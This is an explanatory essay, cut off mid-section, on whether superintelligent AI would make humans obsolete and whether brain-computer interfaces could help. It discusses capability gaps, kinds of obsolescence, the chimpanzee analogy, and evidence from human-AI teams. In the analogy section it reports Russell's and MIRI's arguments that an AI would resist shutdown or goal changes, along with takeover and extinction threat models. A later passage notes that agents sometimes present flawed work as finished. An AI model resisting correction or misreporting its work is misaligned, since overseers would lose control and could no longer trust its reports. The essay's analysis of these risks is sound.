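# Would superintelligent AI make humans obsolete, and could brain-computer interfaces prevent it?

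## The argument and the terms it uses

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that used to require a human mind, such as translating, diagnosing, programming and proving theorems. Many researchers expect it to become far better than any human at nearly all such work. Some of them also expect that human opinions and actions will then affect history about as little as those of chimpanzees do now. Humans would then be obsolete, though that term needs a more precise definition.

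Other people accept this forecast and propose connecting brains directly to computers so that humans can keep up. In his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge listed several routes to superhuman intelligence, including an interface so intimate that its user would count as superhumanly intelligent. The best-known advocate today is the entrepreneur Elon Musk. Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI as IA*, summarize his reasoning as the claim that AI threatens to make humans obsolete unless they merge with it.

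### The six premises

Put together, the forecast and the remedy make a single argument.

1. AI will come to far exceed humans in ability.
2. Influence over events follows relative ability.
3. So humans will become irrelevant to what happens.
4. The human handicap is largely slow communication with machines.
5. A neural interface, meaning a direct link between brain and computer, can remove that handicap.
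6. It can do so in time, before humans have lost their influence.

Line 3 is a conclusion drawn from lines 1 and 2. Lines 4 to 6 are a plan to fix the problem, and the plan could fail in several ways without making the forecast less likely. Humans may lag because brains think too slowly, in which case a faster link would only deliver answers that nobody can follow. Communication may be the problem, but electrodes may be unable to fix it. Or a good implant may reach the market ten years after machines have taken over the decisions.

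Kitamura (2025), in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, offers a small mathematical model in which a brain-computer interface works but does not keep its user from becoming obsolete. In the model, AI ability grows exponentially. A person with an interface has the brain's own capacity, Φ, plus whatever the machine adds, which can grow without limit. But Kitamura assumes that the processing behind a person's genuine consent has to happen in the brain, and that the brain can exchange information with the machine no faster than Φ allows. The capacity for genuine decisions therefore has a fixed ceiling, however good the machine gets, and AI ability eventually passes it. Kitamura's proposed remedy is to add lab-grown brain tissue. The model contains no measurements, and its conclusion depends almost entirely on the assumption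 about consent, which anyone who thinks the machine could become part of the person deciding will reject. Still, the model shows that it is at least coherent for an interface to work and its user to become obsolete anyway.

Even if the plan succeeds, it may be unnecessary. If influence does not depend on ability, people would not need implants to stay relevant, though they might still want them for other reasons.

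The argument therefore depends heavily on premise 2, the link between ability and influence. The usual reason for accepting it, given by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) in *Superintelligence*, is that humans owe their dominant position on Earth to their brains, since their muscles and teeth are unexceptional. But the premise is too simple as a general rule, because cognitive ability does not by itself confer economic or political power. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that an AI needs some channel through which to act, such as a software tool, a company's workflow or a person who takes its advice.

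Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, makes the missing step explicit. He models humans and AI as two parties who bargain over resources. In the model, whether trade alone can leave humans better off than they were before AI depends on how well the AI can manage without human labour and institutions, not on its raw capability. Humans hold their position only while they have leverage, because the AI needs them or they can seriously damage its interests, or while the AI is aligned, meaning that it gives weight to how humans fare. Mohseni assumes that this leverage shrinks as AI capability grows, and he defends the assumption but does not derive it. His model also tracks how well off humans are rather than how much they decide. Still, it suggests a better reading of premise 2: a large enough lead in ability lets AI do without humans, and those who are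 not needed lose their say.

Most of the disputes concern a single premise. The comparison with chimpanzees bears on premise 2, as does the question of whether a less capable party can keep power and income through law, property or usefulness. Whether bandwidth limits people bears on premise 4, the performance of actual implants on premise 5, and the relative speed of implant and AI development on premise 6. Another dispute concerns an unwritten last step, from "the interface works" to "humans still matter". Merging means joining a brain to an AI so closely that the two act as one agent. That agent could have enormous influence while its human part had none, and people disagree about whether the human would still be in charge.

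### Superintelligence and the capability gap

Premise 1 is about superintelligence, which means an AI much better than the best humans at practically every cognitive task. The definition comes, in substance, from Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998). It doesn't specify how the AI works or whether it is conscious. It excludes even the strongest chess program, which can only play chess.

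Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) set a higher bar for superintelligence in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report. The system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem, and it must do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. The experts can use only the technology of 2010, because otherwise they could build a superintelligence and have it solve the problem.

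The same researchers consider a "human obsolescence" definition, under which an AI qualifies once it does as well alone as it does with a large group of humans. They decide against it, partly because it could mislead. Even if people could add no useful thinking, they say, people would still be needed to direct the AI toward ends that people find worthwhile. This is a fair point about ability, but it is less reassuring about human influence because it assumes that the AI would keep serving human ends, which premise 3 puts in doubt.

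In October 2026, AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how hard certain logic problems are for any computer. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow describes the machine-checked proof in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). In November, AI proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum speed-ups, as Scott Aaronson reports in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026). Genewein and colleagues report that AI also found nearly a thousand security flaws, with draft patches, in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. They call current models superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to match an ordinary person in every area.

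The capability gap is the difference in what two parties can do across most cognitive tasks. It has three components: quality, speed and number of copies. This division comes from chapter 3 of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which is summarised in the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5*. A gap in quality means that one party can do intellectual work that the other cannot do, however long it tries. Humans have this advantage over other animals. A gap in speed means that one party can do the same work in less time. According to the guide, electronic components run about ten million times faster than neurons and could exchange signals about two million times faster. Bostrom's third category is collective superintelligence, in which many smaller minds work together. For AI this mostly means copies, because a computer can duplicate a trained system along with everything it has learned.

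These advantages are not fully interchangeable. In the guide's example, a person searching for a fact on the internet would find it ten times sooner at ten times normal speed, while ten people at normal speed would find it only a little sooner than one. A commenter under the guide is more doubtful about the value of numbers, claiming that the number of scientists rose perhaps a thousandfold or more between 1800 and 2000 while the total of recognised major advances stayed flat. Others reply that the easy discoveries had already been made. The commenter's figures fit either explanation, but a billion copies need not be worth a billion times as much as one.

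### Interfaces and bits

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital minds that grow with computing power: fast input and output, fast internal processing, large working memory, the ability to move between machines, exact copying, and direct sharing of experience. Premise 4 in effect rests on the assumption that input and output speed accounts for most of the human disadvantage. A brain implant also addresses that advantage more directly than the other five.

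A brain-computer interface (BCI) is a device that reads signals from the brain into a computer, writes signals into the brain, or does both. To read signals, a BCI uses sensors that pick up traces of brain activity and software that estimates from them what the person is trying to do, such as move a cursor left. Erler and Müller distinguish invasive devices, which surgeons implant, from non-invasive ones, such as a cap of electrodes on the scalp. Implants give clearer readings but carry risks of bleeding, infection and brain damage. People with paralysis have used BCIs to operate tablets, wheelchairs and robotic limbs.

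The bit is the usual measure of the information sent through such a link. One bit is one yes-or-no choice between equally likely answers. Two bits are enough to pick one item out of four, three to pick one out of eight, and twenty to pick one out of about a million. Someone who correctly selects one of eight equally likely icons every second is sending three bits per second. The implant may record far more electrical data in that time, but the person is still communicating only which icon they want.

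### Three kinds of obsolescence

The philosopher John Danaher, in *Technological Change and Human Obsolescence*, defines obsolescence as "the state of no longer being useful or used", and adds that it is always relative to some goal or standard. His example is human computers, the people whom scientific and military projects once employed to do arithmetic. They became obsolete because machines raised the standard beyond their reach, even though they were as good at arithmetic as before. A claim that humans are obsolete is therefore incomplete until someone says what they are obsolete for, and the debate about AI contains at least three answers.

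- **Economic obsolescence:** human work no longer earns enough to live on, because machines do it better or more cheaply.
- **Political obsolescence:** humans can no longer decide, or block, what their societies do.
- **Historical irrelevance:** the course of events would be much the same whatever humans thought or did.

People can keep political power after they stop earning wages, but writers often treat the two losses as one. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, includes a forecast of a "massive new unworking class" without "any economic, political or even artistic value". Retired people do not live on wages, yet they still have political power. In the 2024 presidential election, 74.7% of American citizens aged 65 or over voted, according to USAFacts' *How many Americans voted in 2024?*, compared with 65.3% of all adult citizens, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's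 *2024 Presidential Election Voting and Registration Tables Now Available* (2025). The parallel with AI is loose, because machines did not push retired people out of work.

People can also be needed without having a say. Migrant workers make up over 91 percent of Qatar's population, according to Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2025* (2025), and the country relies on their labour. Yet they cannot form unions or strike, as Minky Worden of Human Rights Watch notes in Insideworldfootball's *HRW report warns that kafala labour system is alive and killing*.

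Economic obsolescence does not have to mean poverty, either. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and his co-authors, describes a future in which labour's share of income drifts towards zero while people live well on investments or state payments. They lose their influence over economic decisions, but their prosperity might hide the loss. Sienicki and Sienicki allow for a political version of obsolescence, in which humans stay numerous and rich but permanently lose their influence over the direction of civilisation. They distinguish this from delegation, because a society that lets machines run its power grid has given up nothing essential if it can take the job back.

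Historical irrelevance is the strongest of the three claims, and it does not follow from the other two. An infant earns nothing and decides nothing, yet its parents rearrange their lives around its crying because they care about it. Humans under an AI that cared about them might be in a similar position. People can also become irrelevant while keeping all their legal powers, as a parliament would if nothing important in its country depended on its votes any longer.

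### The test for irrelevance

To call a person or event historically irrelevant is to make a claim about what would have happened without them. The philosopher Yemima Ben-Menahem argues in *If Counterfactuals Were Excluded from Historical Reasoning* (2016) that nobody can explain what it means to make a difference without comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. She also argues that evidence can confirm or refute such comparisons.

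MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022) express the comparison as a number in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*. If a feature of the world lasts for a time T given a certain event, and the event added ΔT of that time, the feature's contingency on the event is ΔT / T. Suppose a forest stands for 100 years after a campaign to protect it, and would have stood for 90 without the campaign. Its contingency on the campaign is 10/100, or 0.1. The contingency would be 1 if the forest would not have existed at all without the campaign, and 0 if the campaign made no difference.

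They designed the measure for particular decisions and events. Applied to humanity, it tests whether the large features of the future, such as who or what controls the Earth's resources or whether there are wars, would depend hardly at all on anything humans might want or try. The measure has to be applied to all humans together, because a single voter scores close to zero today and that doesn't make electorates irrelevant.

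One complication in reading the result is that an outcome can be sensitive to what someone does without that person having influence over it. In *Historical contingency*, Ben-Menahem proposes that an outcome is more contingent the more it depends on initial conditions. By that standard, a chimpanzee's sneeze might matter a great deal if it shifted the path of a storm months later. For humans to have the kind of influence people worry about losing, a change in what humans were aiming for would have to change events to match.

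The other complication is that humans could be decisive in 2026 and irrelevant in 2060, if what they do now fixes the goals of later machines. Bostrom emphasizes this advantage in *Superintelligence*, writing that humans "get to make the first move". So premise 3 is a forecast about what people do after the capability gap has opened. It gives no reason to think that present choices don't matter, and if anything it makes them more important.

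Humans could fail the test without their lives being worth any less. A hen in a battery cage has no effect on agricultural policy, but its suffering is still bad. Danaher rejects the idea that usefulness measures the value of a life. He also doubts that humans could become obsolete in every respect at once, because many human activities were never a means to anything else. Chess programs have long beaten every human player, but people still enter tournaments, work at their game and enjoy it.

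## The case that a large gap would leave humans without influence

Gorillas and chimpanzees are much stronger than people, and both lived in African forests before modern humans existed. Yet loggers, farmers, park rangers and governments now decide what happens to those forests. Common estimates put the number of wild chimpanzees between 170,000 and 300,000, compared with more than eight billion humans. Mountain gorillas have increased in number since the 1980s, but only because people decided to protect them.

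Bostrom writes in *Superintelligence* that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and that human fate would likewise come to depend on what a superintelligence did. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this the gorilla problem. According to The Next Web, he asks whether humans can keep their "supremacy and autonomy" in a world with far more intelligent machines. Musk makes a similar comparison, using a house cat instead of a gorilla.

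Humans can harm apes without hating them. Planners can build a road that cuts a forest in two without ever thinking about the chimpanzees that live there. People who find the comparison with apes convincing expect that humans could lose out to a superintelligence in the same incidental way.

Staying ahead in a few respects would not help humans much either. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, has argued that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless. Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, answers that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, even for strings of digits. That advantage has not helped them, and he writes that they survive "only because we deign to allow it".

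The gap between AI and humans could also end up wider than the one between humans and apes. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that wants governments to intervene in AI development, argues this in *The Problem*. The birth canal limited the size of the human brain, but developers can sometimes give an AI ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips. In *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, a supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares ask what good it would do a person to control ten computers at once by thought if an AI could control a million, ten thousand times faster.

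The two cases differ in that people are building AI, whereas apes did not build humans. People can therefore try to choose AI's goals and keep the ability to switch it off. Russell doubts that an off switch would be much use, because a superintelligence would have foreseen the attempt and taken steps against it. He compares the plan to beating a champion Go program by just putting stones on the right squares.

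His reply also assumes that the AI has an objective it can serve better by staying on. Russell thinks this is true of nearly any fixed objective, since a machine that is off cannot pursue anything. MIRI expects an AI to resist changes to its goals for the same reason. An AI that accepted correction would be an exception, and the dispute is about whether developers can build one. MIRI's researchers think the field is nowhere near doing so, and its research leaders put the chance of human extinction at more than 90% unless governments act aggressively. Humans could also become irrelevant without going extinct.

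Vinding (2020) objects to the comparison in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, arguing that humans can understand far more about any possible intelligence than chimpanzees can about people. The forum post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* criticizes it for relying on a sample size of one. However, one can argue for the same conclusion without this comparison.

### The value of a worse adviser

The better a superintelligence became at making decisions, the less often human advice would influence it. Humans could advise a superintelligence, whereas chimpanzees cannot advise a forestry ministry, and good advice might influence what it did even if humans had no power to compel it. But advice has an effect only when it changes a decision, and a competent decision-maker takes advice only when it seems likely to improve the decision.

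Take an AI that answers yes-or-no questions correctly 95% of the time, and a human adviser who is right 60% of the time. Suppose their errors are independent, so that the human does neither better nor worse than usual on the questions that the AI gets wrong. Over 100 questions, the average results look like this:

| | Human right | Human wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **AI right** | 57 | 38 |
| **AI wrong** | 3 | 2 |

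The two disagree on 41 questions, of which the AI gets 38 right and the human 3. If the AI deferred to the human every time they disagreed, it would correct 3 errors and introduce 38, and its accuracy would fall from 95% to 60%. On the 59 questions where they agree, the AI can raise its confidence from 95% to about 97%, but its answers stay the same. With no other information, the AI is therefore most accurate if it ignores the human's answers.

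If the AI's accuracy rises to 99.9% while the human's stays at 60%, they disagree on about 4,000 of 10,000 questions, and the human is right in 6 of those cases. The AI would have to look into 667 objections to find a good one, up from about 14, even though the human adviser, like Danaher's human computers, has not become any worse.

This simple model may make humans look more dispensable than they are, partly because it treats all questions alike. Suppose instead that the AI has only a 55% chance of being right on each of 10 of the 100 questions, is almost never wrong on the other 90, and can tell which are which. It should then follow the human on the ten hard questions, and would get half a question more right per hundred on average. A worse adviser can therefore still help on particular questions, though only slightly in this example.

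The model also limits the human to a verdict, but people usually give reasons too. Even a student who often gets poor marks can correct a professor by pointing out a dropped minus sign, because the professor can check that line in seconds. If checking an objection takes little effort compared with the harm an error would do, it may be worth hearing people out even when only one objection in 667 is sound.

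Large numbers of advisers could do better still. The first AI has odds of 19 to 1 of being right, and each adviser has odds of 1.5 to 1. If the advisers' errors are independent, their odds multiply when they agree. Seven advisers who all disagreed with the AI would have combined odds of about 17 to 1, not quite enough to justify overruling it, but eight would have odds of about 26 to 1. A majority vote among 101 such advisers would be right about 98% of the time, more often than the AI. Overruling the AI that is right 99.9% of the time would take 18 unanimous advisers. But people read the same newspapers and learn from the same textbooks, so a hundred people hold far fewer than a hundred independent opinions. Copies of an AI are probably even less independent.

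The human contribution most likely to last seems to be information that the decision-maker can't get any other way. A patient knows where it hurts, and an excellent doctor needs that information as much as a mediocre one does. Sensors and medical records might eventually replace some of these reports, but an AI that wanted to serve people would probably still need some evidence of what they want.

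The example covers only advice. Votes, property and law can let people impose a choice that a better-informed machine considers wrong, and whether people would keep those powers is a separate question. The powers would come under pressure, though, because each time the less accurate party uses them to overrule the more accurate one, the expected result is a worse decision.

### Instructions to an obedient superintelligence

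Humans might become irrelevant even if an AI did whatever they wanted. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Conitzer argues that such an AI would be hard to instruct because it would have options that human concepts fit badly or not at all. Nobody can give an example of an option that no human could think of, so Conitzer writes the imagined memoirs of humans who have devoted themselves to carrying out the wishes of ants.

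In the first memoir, the humans build bridges for the colony and spear anteaters, which are things ants could want. But the humans never study disease, so they cannot help when one strikes and the colonies collapse. In the second, the humans have more freedom. They get their satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they farm them to have more to kill. Sometimes an anteater reaches the ants before the humans kill it. The ants cannot object to the farms because they have no concept of a farm.

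Other memoirs add restrictions that would prevent this. Humans who may only give information cannot explain infection to an ant. If they may take only actions that an ant would recognise, they can lead a sick ant away from the colony but cannot give it an antifungal drug. In a later memoir, everyone works for the ants, but no ant takes part in the decisions. A Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences debates what ants would want if they understood physics, while engineers build spaceships to carry out its rulings.

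Conitzer offers this as a reason for pessimism about controlling a superintelligence without crippling it. It is less conclusive as an argument that humans would become irrelevant. In one memoir, the humans treat the ant hill as sacred and turn whole planets over to protecting the ants on Earth. The ants have shaped a good part of the galaxy without knowing what a planet is, and the galaxy would look different if they had cared about something else. An obedient superintelligence could similarly give some human wishes far more effect than they have ever had. But humans would lose influence over questions they could not understand well enough to have a wish about, and there might be a great many of those.

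Conitzer assumes that somebody has worked out how to make the AI obedient, which MIRI doubts. He also explicitly excludes the possibility that humans merge with AI and so come to share its concepts. His argument is therefore about people who remain roughly as they are.

### Chess and other mixed teams

Chess has the longest record of how useful human advice remains as machines improve. In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. The following year Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in a match where both could consult a computer. Chess programs at the time calculated well but often misjudged long-term plans, so a person who noticed these mistakes could improve on the programs' choices. In 2005 two American amateurs with ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any combination of people and machines, finishing ahead of grandmasters who also had chess programs.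 Kasparov credited their success to how they managed their computers.

The human contribution then shrank, because better engines made fewer errors for a person to catch and a growing proportion of human corrections were themselves mistakes. Nobody can say exactly when that contribution ended, but by the late 2010s a player who overruled a leading engine was nearly always wrong. In top-level correspondence chess, where the rules allow engines and a move can take days, almost every game now ends in a draw, so a skilled human has very little opportunity to affect the result.

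This fits the adviser example closely, but chess suits the argument unusually well. The whole board is visible and the rules define exactly what counts as winning, so the human has no private information to add and no disputed goal to help settle. Even in chess, people stayed useful after a machine could beat them. For years after Deep Blue, a human and an engine together could still beat an engine playing alone.

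AI has passed through the range of human ability much faster in other games. According to MIRI, Go programs went from never winning a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest within a year. In the strategy video game *Slay the Spire*, the best general-purpose models went from struggling to win at all to winning over 90% of runs at the basic difficulty in six months, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. If AI improves this quickly in other fields, the period when teams of humans and AI do best could be short there too.

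Outside games, the most systematic evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024). The researchers began with 5,126 papers and kept the 74 that reported how well people alone, an AI alone, and the two together performed. These papers covered 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, and yielded 370 effect sizes. The researchers compared results using Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations.

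Teams of people and AI outperformed people working alone by 0.64 standard deviations on average, but did worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Where people were better than the AI, the team outperformed both by 0.46, but where the AI was better, the team did worse than the AI alone by 0.54.

In one set of experiments, an AI spotted fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy, people with 55%, and the two together with 69%. The AI was also 73% accurate at identifying birds, but people were 81% accurate and the combination reached 90%. If people had always kept their own answer when they disagreed with the AI about a bird, or always taken the AI's, the combination could not have exceeded 81%, so they must have had some sense of when to trust the AI over themselves. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that, in general, people who are worse at a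 task are also worse at judging when to defer.

These results leave open whether human input was useful where the AI was better. The person made the final decision in over 95% of the systems, so the loss measures the effect of leaving the less accurate party in charge. An AI that made the final decision and weighed the person's opinion sensibly might have lost nothing, or even gained a little. Using the better of two noisy scores as the baseline also makes that baseline look slightly stronger than it is. For the argument about influence, though, the loss from human authority may be the more important finding, because it gives organisations that notice it a reason to take the final decision away from their staff.

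The type of task mattered as well. Teams did worse by 0.27 on decisions, where people chose from fixed options. They did better by 0.19 on tasks where they created something, such as a text or an image, but this could be chance because there were only 34 such effect sizes. Only three of the experiments tested a planned division of labour, in which each side does the parts that suit it. Their average result was positive but could also be chance. The meta-analysis also left out tasks that neither people nor AI could do alone, which is where a team would have the most to offer.

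All of these experiments predate the models of 2026, so their average result is not a reliable guide to the present, but the split still gives some guidance. As AI overtakes people at more tasks, more teams will be in the same position as the one that judged hotel reviews.

### What people still contribute

More recent evidence comes mostly from people's actual jobs, and it shows humans still contributing a great deal. *Research acceleration* (2026), by ChatGPT's maker OpenAI, reports how much of the company's own research its AI agents can do. Agents are AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps. In October 2026, agents working without human help completed an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. People still had to step in on most tasks of these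 lengths, although that share had fallen quickly.

The rates vary widely by type of work. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) gives 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that serves finished models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds 69% for communication and 58% for analysis. It also reports that agents sometimes present work as finished when it contains errors that take people a lot of effort to correct. OpenAI cautions that part of the improvement may come from researchers changing which tasks they hand over.

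In an internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather have the newest internal model than a mid-career human engineer together with a model from 2024. This means that these researchers value two years of AI progress more than they value a colleague, not that the engineer would add nothing. A closer test of whether the human had become redundant would have compared the newest model alone with the newest model plus an engineer. The respondents also work for the company that makes the model.

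While people remain necessary, better AI can increase how much each of them influences. According to Infobae, the average OpenAI researcher in October was running the equivalent of 5.7 working days of agent time per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May. A person who directs that much work has more influence over the result than one who does it all by hand. In Bostrom's comparison with horses, quoted in Noema's *AI Could Doom The Human Race Within A Century, Oxford Professor Says*, carriages and ploughs at first made horses much more productive, and cars and tractors replaced them only later. Human influence over AI's output can likewise grow today and still be lost later, as happened in chess.

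The research group Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work, which includes graphic design and planning research projects, and judged them by the standards it applies to people. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that they didn't rely on ordinary benchmarks because these tend to contain tasks that are easy to grade and developers sometimes train models specifically for them. In October, the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models, including the newest from Anthropic and OpenAI, met the standard for an employee.

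Work that is two-thirds right can still save a person a lot of time, but someone has to do the rest, and that person largely determines whether the result is fit to publish. The exact score doesn't mean much, because the test covers one organisation's tasks and Epoch's staff set the standard. But the test is good evidence that AI's success on hard, well-defined problems has not yet made people unnecessary in ordinary office work.

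Humans supply, among other things, knowledge of what they want, the contribution that the adviser example suggested would last longest. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, finds that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wants. This may be a fault of one model, since Mowshowitz had thought the problem no longer occurred.

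Even when a person sets the goal, an AI may make nearly all the other decisions. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, a post on the blog One Useful Thing, describes how its writer told Claude Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would make at least $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time each month. The model considered 22 ideas and chose a service that tells equipment sales representatives which local park and water projects are getting funding. It read public agendas from 201 city and county governments to produce the first issues. The AI thus decided what the business would be, within the requirements he had set. He could still have rejected its choice, and he thinks that current models fall well behind people in important parts of many tasks.

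By their own account, the people who develop AI still supply most of its new ideas. OpenAI's pre-training researchers, who work on the first and largest stage of training, credited people with every idea they considered central to GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, Infobae reports that they described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said that the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers on later stages of training and on safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named for both models. One researcher had no confidence that humans would keep this advantage for long, while others complained that the agents lacked research taste and produced low-quality work that needed close review. It is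 hard to say who deserves credit for an idea that came out of a conversation, and the researchers had an interest in the answer.

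## Whether the comparison with chimpanzees holds

Critics of the comparison mostly accept that humans control the fate of chimpanzees, but they deny that a superintelligence would have roughly the same relation to humans. They think humans crossed a threshold that chimpanzees never crossed, and that AI could not cross another that would separate it from humans in the same way.

### Steps that happen only once

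Vinding gives the fullest version of this objection. Humans have symbolic language, which lets them describe things nobody has seen, such as the early universe, and technology that each generation inherits and improves. Chimpanzees, on his account, have neither, so humans gained two entirely new abilities, and nobody can take that first step again. Astronomers already predict the motion of the planets very accurately, so a superior mind could only make the predictions slightly better. Biologists have already discovered the theory of evolution and can now only refine it. A chimpanzee uses the energy in its food, while humanity harvests hundreds of quintillions of joules a year, and a civilisation that harvested more would only be extending what humans already do.

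He concludes that existing physics, economics and game theory will still apply to future AI, and that a single system is unlikely to pull far ahead of everyone else overnight. He adds that this is no reason for complacency.

But differences of degree can decide who rules. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, both armies had language, writing, metalworking and firearms. The Anglo-Egyptian side also had machine guns and better artillery, and it killed about 12,000 men while losing about 50. People could likewise lose to something that was merely much better at what they already do, even if no fundamentally new abilities remain to be gained.

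A zero-to-one step is also easier to recognise afterwards than in advance. Someone watching early humans 200,000 years ago would have seen an ape with good stone tools. Exact copying, one advantage of digital minds, is something humans can't do at all. A commenter under *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* suggests that copying, together with potential immortality, could be the next divide. Copying may matter much less than language did, but it is hard to describe as more of something people already have.

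### Chimpanzees that build on each other's ideas

Vinding's figure of zero may not be quite right either. Chimpanzees in the Congo region push a strong stick through hard soil to reach an underground termite nest. Then they pull a plant stem through their teeth to give it a brush-like tip, and fish the termites out with it. In *Population connectivity shapes the distribution and complexity of chimpanzee cumulative culture* (2024), Gunasekaram, Battiston and colleagues looked for signs that chimpanzees had developed such techniques in stages. They compared the genetic links between groups at 35 sites with how each group got its food.

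Techniques that need several tools in sequence showed the strongest links between populations that now live far apart. This would be expected if chimpanzees rarely invent these techniques and usually acquire them from other groups. Young females probably carry them, because they are the ones who move to new communities. According to the University of Zurich's *"Genetic Time Machine" Reveals Complex Chimpanzee Cultures*, past female migration also connected sites with a complex toolset to sites with a simpler version of it, which suggests that the complex version developed from the simple one.

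An experiment supports this. In *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, Van Leeuwen, Detroy and colleagues (2024) gave two groups of chimpanzees, 66 animals in all, a puzzle box that took three steps to open. None of them opened it in three months. The researchers then trained one chimpanzee in each group to open the box and let the others watch. Over the next three months, 14 of the 66 learned to open it (details from Scimex's *Chimps can learn to solve puzzles by watching each other*).

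Most of the chimpanzees didn't learn. Van Leeuwen warns, in Utrecht University's *Chimpanzees are able to learn from their conspecifics what they cannot innovate*, that this is only one study and that humans are much more inclined to learn from each other. Humans will even copy actions that seem to have no purpose. Researchers still disagree about whether any other primate has cumulative culture, as *The evolution of the concepts of ‘primate culture’ in Western science* describes. Andrea Migliano, one of the senior researchers on the genetic study, told Scientific American that rigid hierarchies, limited migration between groups and the lack of spoken language restrict how much culture chimpanzees can accumulate.

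If chimpanzees have a faint version of cumulative culture, this hurts Vinding's argument more than it helps. It would mean that humans got their lead by doing much more of something other apes do a little, until the process became self-reinforcing. A difference of degree would have grown to look like a difference of kind, and there is no obvious reason why that could happen only once. Vinding could still argue from language, where the gap does look close to absolute.

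### Individual brains and shared knowledge

A related objection is that humans dominate chimpanzees mainly because of shared knowledge, so we shouldn't expect a cleverer individual to achieve the same result. The best-known evidence comes from *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, in which Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) gave the same set of tests to 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans in African and Indonesian sanctuaries and to 105 German children aged two and a half. The children could talk but were years away from reading or school.

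The 16 tasks took each participant three to five hours. Some concerned the physical world, such as tracking a reward when its container moved, judging which of two quantities was larger, or using a noise to locate food. Others were social, such as copying a solution, following someone's gaze, or telling what a person was trying and failing to do. The scores are the share of correct responses.

| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
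|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Using a stick to get a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| **All social tasks** | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86% | 10% | 7% |

The children led only in the social area, and their lead was by far the largest in learning from a demonstration. If humans simply had more general intelligence, the children should have led in both areas. Herrmann and colleagues infer that humans evolved special skills for learning what their group knows, and that they later use those skills to develop most of their other abilities.

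The result doesn't show that adult humans and adult chimpanzees have similar minds, because the study compared toddlers with apes whose average age was ten for the chimpanzees and six for the orangutans. It tested copying a solution with a single task of three trials. The children also did better on three of the four tests of cause and effect, and the researchers accept that humans might specialise in understanding hidden causes in general, with other people's intentions as one example. Humans also designed and ran the tests, though the researchers found no sign in earlier work that this made much difference.

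Still, the cultural explanation fits the historical record. David Chapman, quoted in a comment on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, points out that for hundreds of thousands of years humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees. Their power then grew enormously, though their brains changed little. Someone dropped alone into a forest today would probably not survive long, however intelligent they were.

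This counts against imagining a superintelligence as a lone genius that works everything out from nothing, but developers train AI systems on a large part of what people have ever written. Commenters under the same post estimate that it takes 20 to 30 years to train a human expert and seconds to minutes to copy an AI. One of them imagines waking for one day a month while everyone else carries on as usual, and expects to be overwhelmed after a few such days. That person would have the same intelligence, language and books as everyone else, but would be about thirty times slower.

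The cultural explanation doesn't make the comparison much more comforting. If humans beat apes by accumulating knowledge faster, what matters now is whether people or AI systems will accumulate it faster. Some of that process can't be hurried, because crops take a season to grow and drug trials take years. This supports Vinding's doubt about an overnight takeover, but it wouldn't prevent a gap between people and AI from opening over a few decades.

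### Whether any mind could be beyond understanding

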